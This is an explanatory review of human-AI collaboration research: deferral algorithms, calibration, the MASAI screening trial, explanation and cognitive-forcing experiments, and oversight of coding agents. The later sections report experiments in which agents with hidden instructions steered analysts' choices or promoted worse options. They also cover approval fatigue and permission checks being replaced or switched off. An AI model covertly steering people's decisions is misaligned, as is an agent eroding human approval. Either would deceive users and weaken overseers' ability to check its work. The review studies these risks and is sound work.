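Agarwal and colleagues used their radiologists' results to calculate the best way to divide the X-rays between radiologists and the AI. If a missed disease cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time would cost more than the errors it prevented. If a missed disease cost enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. Nobody tested this division on patients.

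*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a division of this kind, using fact-checking instead of X-rays. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. The researchers used the results to predict how accurate different arrangements would be.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
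| People without AI advice | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People with AI advice on every statement | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with advice | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested all of these arrangements except AI alone on new participants, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Splitting the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving people advice on all of them, but showing people the AI's advice on the uncertain statements added almost nothing. People added little when the AI was confident partly because they tried less hard. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

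The best split depends on the AI. The researchers recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. People would still receive a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but accuracy would be only negligibly better than with the AI alone. Whether an AI should ever decide without a human depends on more than accuracy.

### Learning to defer

Instead of sorting cases by hand, a system can learn from data which ones to pass on. This approach is called learning to defer, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) set out a widely used version. The system works in three steps:

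1. A classifier, trained on past cases with known answers, estimates how likely its own answer to a new case is to be right.
2. A second component, the rejector, has learned from a sample of the person's past decisions. It estimates how likely the person is to be right on the same case.
3. The system compares the two and either decides the case or passes it on.

If x is the case and c is the cost of asking the person, the system defers when:

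expected loss of AI(x) > expected loss of person(x) + c

Suppose every error has a loss of 1 and asking the person adds a loss of 0.05. For a hard case in the example, the AI's expected loss is 0.30 and the person's is 0.15, or 0.20 once asking is included, so the system defers. For an easy case, the expected loss is 0.01 if the system decides and 0.10 if it defers, so it decides. If asking added a loss of more than 0.15, the system would decide every case itself, even though the person is better at the hard ones.

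An AI that has learned to defer hands a decision to a person only when it predicts that the person will do better, rather than whenever it is unsure. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car handed over whenever it was unsure, it might give control to a driver who would do even worse.

### When the estimates are wrong

The comparison depends on the quality of its estimates. Estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70 in 100 answers given a 70% chance of being right are right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer* found that the standard training method produced poorly calibrated estimates of whether the expert would be right.

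If the AI in the example is right on 70% of hard cases but reports 90% confidence, its expected loss appears to be 0.10. That is less than the person's 0.15, so the system never defers to the person. Accuracy falls from 96.2% to 93.2%, which eliminates the whole benefit of splitting cases between them.

Estimates can also be right on average and still be useless for deciding which cases to pass to the person. If the AI put its chance of being right at 93.2% on every case, that could be correct overall, but it would not distinguish one case from another. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the estimates used by the rejector, the component that decides which cases to pass on, must be fine-grained enough to identify those on which the person is better. The more specialised the person's expertise, the more detail the rejector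 needs. A rejector that could capture all of that expertise might make the person unnecessary.

A system can't divide cases between itself and a person in the best possible way if the person has relevant information that the system lacks. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of a certain type of scan. A radiologist is right on 95% of those where the patient's history is informative and on 65% of the rest, and the two groups are equally common. Without the history, the system can use only the radiologist's overall accuracy on these scans, which is 80%, so it keeps them all and gets 85% right. Passing on only the scans with an informative history would raise the combined accuracy to 90%. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this limitation is awkward because such private information is a main reason for involving a person.

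*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a rule for combining the confidence levels of a person and an AI can be guaranteed never to do worse than the worse of the two only if it in effect always follows the same one. This holds even if both confidence levels are calibrated. The other can safely decide only "obvious" cases, and high confidence alone does not make a case obvious. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold whatever the cases are like, so a hospital with good records of where its doctors and its AI go wrong can still do better than either alone.

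### When the person changes

Those records can go out of date, because people's accuracy varies even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning. In the invented example, if tiredness lowered the person's accuracy on hard cases from 85% to 70%, the split would be no better than the AI alone.

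Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and adjusts how often it defers to the person. They tested it on photographs with a simulated labeller, whose accuracy followed that of a real person who got much worse partway through. A system that assumed constant skill reached 90.4% accuracy, and one that tracked the changes reached 93.7%. The gain was similar when the researchers replayed the real person's answers, and smaller for two people whose accuracy was steadier. In a test with chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to show the difference between the methods, so that result is weak evidence of the benefit in a real hospital.

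A system that tracks a person's accuracy can measure it only on the cases it passes to them, so if it stops passing cases to someone who is tired, it can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still passing that person an occasional case to check.

The split may also change how people work. If radiologists know that the AI handles the clearly healthy patients, they have reason to expect more disease in the rest. Their past accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard cases may then be a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases left to them. Agarwal and colleagues left such reactions out of their calculations for the X-rays.

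### Dividing attention in breast cancer screening

A hospital can also use AI to decide how much human attention each case receives, while people make every final decision. The largest test of this is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

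*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

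| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The evidence is weaker for fewer missed cancers, which the university also claims in its headline. There were 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with AI and 93 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI, just within the 20% limit the researchers had set for calling the new method no worse.

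The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. This is less of a concern because the gain was in invasive cancers rather than in cancers that had stayed where they began.

MASAI shows that a hospital can cut its radiologists' reading time by nearly half without finding fewer cancers or raising more false alarms. Because the software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each function contributed. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the comparison group was pairs of radiologists working without the software. With no group in which the AI worked alone, the trial can't show whether radiologists using the software did better than the software would have done by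 itself.

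## Which procedures and displays make deference more appropriate?

A hospital can leave every final decision to its doctors and still change what they see, when they see it, and what they gain or lose by deciding correctly. Many such changes make people accept wrong advice less often, but some do so only by making people more sceptical of all advice, so it also matters how often they still accept correct advice.

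### Explanations

Seeing an AI's reasons should help people reject its answer when those reasons are bad, but explanations did not make people more accurate on beer reviews in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions. Everyone with AI advice saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer.

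Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers, whether right or wrong. The book reviews were an exception to this pattern, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's errors there without help. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining two possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less in those cases but were no more accurate overall.

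Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that people skip such explanations because they are too much work to check. Reading an argument about a law-school question, for example, takes about as much effort as answering the question. In their five experiments, 731 people looked for the one true exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

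Drawing the route reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes, where finding the exit alone was slow but following a line was quick. It also raised overall accuracy in those mazes, so people weren't merely rejecting more advice. It did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

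Explanations can therefore help people tell right advice from wrong if they make checking an answer much easier than doing the task. But every wrong answer in these experiments had a visible flaw. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, with nothing as obvious as a wall to show where it fails. Links to sources may come closer to making such errors easy to spot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

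### What a language model shows a radiologist

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested whether the format of an explanation matters to experts. In this 2026 experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

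| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

The last two columns cover cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

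The paper argues that reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Part of the gain from reasoning may have come from GPT-4 being right more often, on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but they had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format.

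More strikingly, these radiologists usually followed the first entry in the ranked list even when it was wrong, although a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. The paper suggests that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

The visual format of an explanation may affect people's trust in an AI more than their accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 doctors explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the AI most with highlighted text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Their average accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable version of the AI, which left little room for improvement.

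### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in photographed meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or record their own answer first.

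| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. People did get better at telling right advice from wrong, since acceptance of wrong advice fell by 16 points and acceptance of right advice by only about five. But right advice was three times as common, so the small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

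Later experiments have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, after they had recorded their own answers. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the advice. Another saw the words that GPT-4o was unsure of highlighted in red or pink, and a third saw its argument without the final answer. These are the results for law-school admission questions:

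| Display | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer seem mainly to have made people more sceptical, although the drop in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice (p = 0.04). It took hardly any extra time, but people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

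No display improved the balance on a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate, and reduced the share who moved towards helpful advice at all from 91% to 67%. People had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and many apparently didn't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a related finding that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than complete solutions did. This fits the maze experiments, because a complete solution is easier to check.

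In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some containing planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the what-if group, but none of the first three groups differed significantly from the fourth.

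After adjustment for individual differences, the result reversed, and the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. The adjusted analysis also reversed which tasks people found harder, so its outcome may have been coded backwards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against such questions.

Other tests of forcing have been discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Recording an answer first did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' trial either. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse. Forcing prompts people to think but can't give them knowledge they lack, so a doctor who has no way to check a heart sound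 gains little from an extra half-minute.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which of these designs work. Participants in the meal experiment found forcing more complex than immediate advice, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people accepted more flawed drafts when given the what-if questions, even though they rated those questions as more helpful.

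### Signals about the case at hand

A warning about a particular answer can direct a doctor's effort where it is most needed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation.

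Three language models from different families produced the rating. According to a copy of the trial's registration published by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the traffic light and the stated accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. But the overall score doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice or made better use of right advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because no physician saw only one.

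Planted errors are also an easy test for the checking models, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations and the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, for instance because much of its training text is out of date, models trained on similar text may make it too.

Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and each of three checking models misses a fifth of those errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so about one error passes all three checks. If they all miss the same fifth, 20 errors pass. Each checking model has the same accuracy in both situations, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

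Now suppose a doctor would catch half of the errors without the light. With it, the doctor catches 80% of those marked red or orange but only 10% of those marked green. If 20 of 100 errors are marked green, the doctor misses 18 of them and 16 of the other 80, or 34 in total instead of 50. The light is still worth having, but without it the doctor would have missed only 10 of the 20 errors the models share. A hospital should therefore test the checking models on errors the first model has actually made, and have people review a sample of the green cases.

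An AI's own confidence has the same weakness. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence passed a certain level, often between 80% and 100%. That rule works well when the AI's confident answers are correct, but it also leads people to accept confident answers that are wrong.

### Training, pay and accountability

AI-literacy courses aim to teach people when a system is likely to fail, but so far they have not fully protected doctors from its errors. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course, yet planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Those in the traffic-light trial had at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and still did better with the extra cues. Because everyone in both trials had been trained, the results don't show how much the courses helped,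 if at all.

Training can also change how much advice people take without making them better at choosing which advice to take. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a programme in which people learned by observation. The programme reduced their cognitive biases and made them accept more advice, which helps only if the advice is good enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-reliance than people who knew almost nothing.

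Practice on cases may work better than general warnings. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check. In one of the maze experiments, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. Money also led people to override wrong answers more often in the "I don't know" experiments. The payment should be for right decisions, because paying only for catching the AI's errors would reward reviewers for rejecting everything.

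Accountability can have a similar effect, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Many workplaces ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system. Agreeing is then the easier and safer choice, even for a person with good grounds for doubt. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would remove that advantage, though it would create some paperwork for people who agree.

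### Planting errors on purpose

To keep airport screeners looking for weapons they rarely find, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After responding or failing to respond, the screener sees a message that the weapon was not real. A hospital could similarly insert known errors into an AI's output. Radiologists would then see errors more often and find out at once when they missed one, and the hospital would have a record of how many they catch.

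A hospital would have to add 89 scans with planted AI errors to a set of 1,000 to raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 10%, which is about 9% more work. If a radiologist caught 27 of the 89 errors, the hospital could estimate that they catch about 30% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. The hospital would also need scans on which the AI is known to be right, to measure how often the radiologist rejects correct output.

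Planting errors for reviewers to find may make them more willing to flag errors without making them better at telling errors from correct advice. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that people in laboratory searches miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback restored that willingness for a while afterwards.

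Greater willingness to object can make decisions worse. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier signal detection example, whose sensitivity is 1.645, checks an AI that is 98% accurate. If planted errors lead the reviewer to use the best threshold for an AI that is only 90% accurate, they will make about six corrections and 15 new mistakes in 1,000 real cases. With the best threshold for 98% accuracy, they would make about one of each. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least three times as harmful as a wrongly rejected output.

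The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If a hospital plants only obvious mistakes, its radiologists will score well but may still miss subtle errors, and they may learn to recognise the fakes. The hospital can't plant kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet. It must remove each planted error before it can affect a patient's care.

### The remedies compared

In this table, a remedy improves discrimination if it reduces over-reliance without an equal rise in under-reliance.

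| Remedy | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are hard to check | Often increase it | Often reduce it | Extra reading | Fairly strong for lay people |
| Explanations that make checking easy | Reduce it on hard tasks | Unclear, though accuracy rose on large mazes | Low | Moderate, but from mazes with a simulated AI |
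| Step-by-step reasoning from a language model | No clear change from a single diagnosis | Little change | About three times as much text | One experiment with radiologists |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Increased it | Little change | About three times as much text | One experiment with radiologists |
| Waiting, clicking or answering first | Reduced it in the original experiment, but not reliably since | Probably a small increase | Up to 30 seconds per case in the original experiment | Mixed |
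| Reminder to verify | Reduced it on one of two tasks | No increase on that task | Almost none | Weak |
| Withholding the final answer | Reduced it | Increased it on one of two tasks | Up to about double the time on advice | Weak |
| Stated accuracy and a traffic light | Probably reduce it | Unknown | Probably low | One trial with 72 physicians |
| AI-literacy course | Unknown | Unknown | 10 to 20 hours | Weak, with no untrained comparison group |
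| Pay for accuracy | Reduces it | Unclear | More effort per case | Moderate for online volunteers |
| Accountability for accuracy | Reduced it | Unknown | More effort per case | Weak, from students in a simulator |
| Planted errors | Should reduce it | May increase it | About 9% more cases in the example | Indirect, from visual searches |

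## What happens to human review when AI does most of the work?

The remedies in the previous section mostly concern one piece of advice about one case. An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as writing a program or analysing data, in many steps, and makes choices along the way that people may not think to question. The AI company Anthropic found in research on its coding agent, Claude Code, that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. The person still approves the finished work, but the agent's choices about how to build it can determine the result.

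### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), tested who really makes such choices. Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect each spent about an hour with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. The analysis involved four choices:

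- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or to compare their levels after statistical adjustment
- whether to cover only the enrolled farms or the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each analyst, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

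On the four choices, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. With no influence from the agent, the figure would be 50%, because a coin toss decided which option the agent took. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss determined about 72% of the analysts' choices. In the other 28%, analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and it matched the agent's half the time.

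| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical choices | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |

The agent's preference had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, and the effect was not statistically significant. But the coin tosses for the analysis had already largely determined that recommendation, so an analyst who challenged only the agent's conclusion would have done so too late. The coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

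According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. Such influence is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect. The 82% figure warrants more caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but few of their accounts showed how much the agent had influenced them. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

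On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, so it could have anchored the analyst's judgment. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with roughly 7% when it agreed.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and 6% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 90 minutes and 55% for analysts without AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the group without AI had only 11 people, who chose to work that way. They may have differed from the others in skill or working habits, and 55% of 11 is only six people.

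In another experiment, reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less of the test so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output.

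The 86% figure may not apply to ordinary use. Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial had only one task, the agent had instructions to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. An analyst with ten years' experience advising farmers might have had firmer views on how to measure a good harvest.

### Is it a fault to follow a good argument?

None of these analysts over-relied on the AI in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. Someone with no opinion about how to weight farms saves time and loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion.

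The board is paying for an analyst to judge which option suits its purpose. A cooperative short of money may care more about yield per unit of cost, while one short of land may care more about yield per hectare. An analyst who would accept a good argument for either option has not compared them. The agent's preference came from a coin toss, so it contained no information about the board's needs.

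The clearer fault is failing to tell the board that another defensible choice could have reversed the recommendation. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses. An agent could run all 16 quickly, and the board would learn more from knowing how many passed its threshold than from one confident estimate. People who choose methods out of habit, without any AI, deserve the same criticism. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

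Following a good argument is also safe only if the options are about equally good, and people may be unable to tell when they are not. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a secret instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful.

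### When everyone has the same adviser

Even if each analyst is right to follow the agent, a problem can arise when many use the same one. Suppose a board asks three analysts to make the same choice between two defensible options. If each is equally likely to choose either, all three will agree 25% of the time. If all three consult an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree 64% of the time. The board may take this agreement as three independent opinions when it is mostly one opinion repeated. If the option turns out to be poor, the same mistake will appear in all their work, with little disagreement to reveal it.

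This could happen even if nobody assigns the agent a preference. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A model's existing beliefs about a topic may matter too. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers with different descriptions of what they were about. The agents reached positive conclusions most often when the description made such a conclusion consistent with the model's beliefs.

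Agents do not always settle on one method, though. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, 20 times each, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code tried more methods, averaging 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

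These results are compatible with the 91%. An agent that must test a broad hypothesis can report dozens of models, while an analyst advising a board usually has to pick one. Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale, a choice where a shared habit would be hard to notice.

### Less time for each item

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. If a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 12 minutes to check one item properly, they can check at most 30 items a day.

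| Items per day | Time for each | Share the reviewer could check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 minutes | 100% |
| 120 | 3 minutes | 25% |
| 720 | 30 seconds | 4% |

Thirty seconds is not much more than the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer described.

Suppose also that 5% of items contain a serious flaw, and that a reviewer finds 80% of flaws in a proper check but 30% in three minutes. With 30 items a day, each properly checked, an average of 1.5 are flawed and the reviewer misses 0.3 of them. With 120 items at three minutes each, six are flawed and the reviewer misses 4.2. Output has risen fourfold, while missed flaws have risen 14-fold.

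A reviewer who properly checked a random 30 of the 120 items would find only 1.2 flaws on average, instead of 1.8. But if the reviewer could pick 30 items that contained four of the six flaws, they would find 3.2 on average. Choosing what to check can therefore matter more than reading faster.

How an overload shows up depends on whether items need the reviewer's approval to take effect. If they do, and a reviewer who can check 30 items a day receives 36, the backlog after 50 working days is 300 items, or ten days' work, and somebody will complain. If items take effect unless the reviewer stops them, no backlog builds up, and the organisation may not notice that nobody is reading them.

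*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites research by Sarkar in which organisations that used a coding agent added 26% more changes to their software than those that did not. If the total time for review stays the same, each change gets about a fifth less.

### From approving to interrupting

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. People approve 97% of these requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often and are easier to judge, or plans may need changing more often than routine commands.

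Like any agreement rate, 97% doesn't show whether people approve the right things. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

This decline fits what designers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers risking their own files. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

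Many users had already stopped approving individual steps, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when necessary, but Kai goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

In the terms used earlier, such a user has changed from a gate to a switch, because the agent used to stop when the user did nothing and now it continues. Someone who looks at four sessions in turn sees each one for at most a quarter of the time, so they may miss a brief mistake that they would have recognised at once if they had been looking. The test with dangerous commands measured approval, so it doesn't show how many such mistakes people interrupt in time.

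People can oversee an AI agent in ways other than approving every step or interrupting it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers watched agents work and reviewed the results, but they also set limits before the agent started and planned the task with it. Setting limits and planning let a person make a few decisions that affect many later steps.

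### Losing practice

Watching a machine do a task is a poor way to stay good at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the ones that are too hard for the machine. People also have to monitor the machine, which is exhausting, and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the ordinary work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation can mean operators need more training than before.

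Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination, by measuring how many growths doctors find without it. In a 2025 study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

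The doctors may have lost some skill or grown used to waiting for the software. But nobody assigned the patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months on either side is also too short to rule out a seasonal effect.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

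| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
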